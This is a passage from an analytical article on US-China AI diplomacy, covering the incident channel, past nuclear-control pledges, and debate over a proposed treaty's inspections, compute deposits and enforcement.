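Xi said that AI must stay under human control, which is closer to the language of a treaty but commits China to nothing specific. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative makes the same demand and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. A treaty that denied chips to outsiders would be hard to reconcile with that position, unless China helped run it. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, so the public account of the summit's results came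 mainly from Washington.

The two governments have agreed on one restriction before. In 2024, according to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, Xi and President Joe Biden pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The pledge was easy to make because neither had much reason to want the opposite. The incident channel is also a modest step, but it matches an early stage of the route that Scher and colleagues describe, in which secure communication channels come one stage before negotiations on limits.

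### What sceptics doubt

The two governments might let each other's inspectors into their data centres, though many people assume they would refuse. Governments have changed their minds about inspection before. Khrushchev would not accept more than three visits a year, but in 1987 the Soviet Union signed a missile treaty that allowed 13 years of inspections. Some military sites would probably stay closed, and the draft allows for automated monitoring and less foreign access at sensitive sites.

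Enforcement is a harder problem. The draft's threat of airstrikes may deter a small country, but it is unlikely to deter China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. Plan A's deposit of computing power is a more believable penalty because enforcing it need not start a war. The deposit also increases what a violator loses if caught, so detection would not have to be as reliable.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the deposit creates its own danger. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI chips than its rival might also destroy both sides' computing just to gain an advantage. Plan A provides no procedure for settling disputes before a country takes that step. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents bargain with, threaten and yell at each other until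 they agree. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this would be a significant improvement on the present situation, and invited better suggestions.

Other critics worry that governments able to inspect every large data centre could read what people ask their AI systems. The same author answered that Plan A would still work if much more AI use stayed private. That answer would satisfy few of these critics, who doubt that governments would keep a promise of privacy once they had the equipment for inspections.

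Even a limit that both sides could verify might not be acceptable to both. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington would probably reject these terms, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. China may also doubt that it needs a deal, since it already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation and might catch up in AI as well.

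Plan A's author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but China's interest in a deal may fade as the United States' interest grows. Equal limits are most likely to be agreed while neither government is confident of winning the race.
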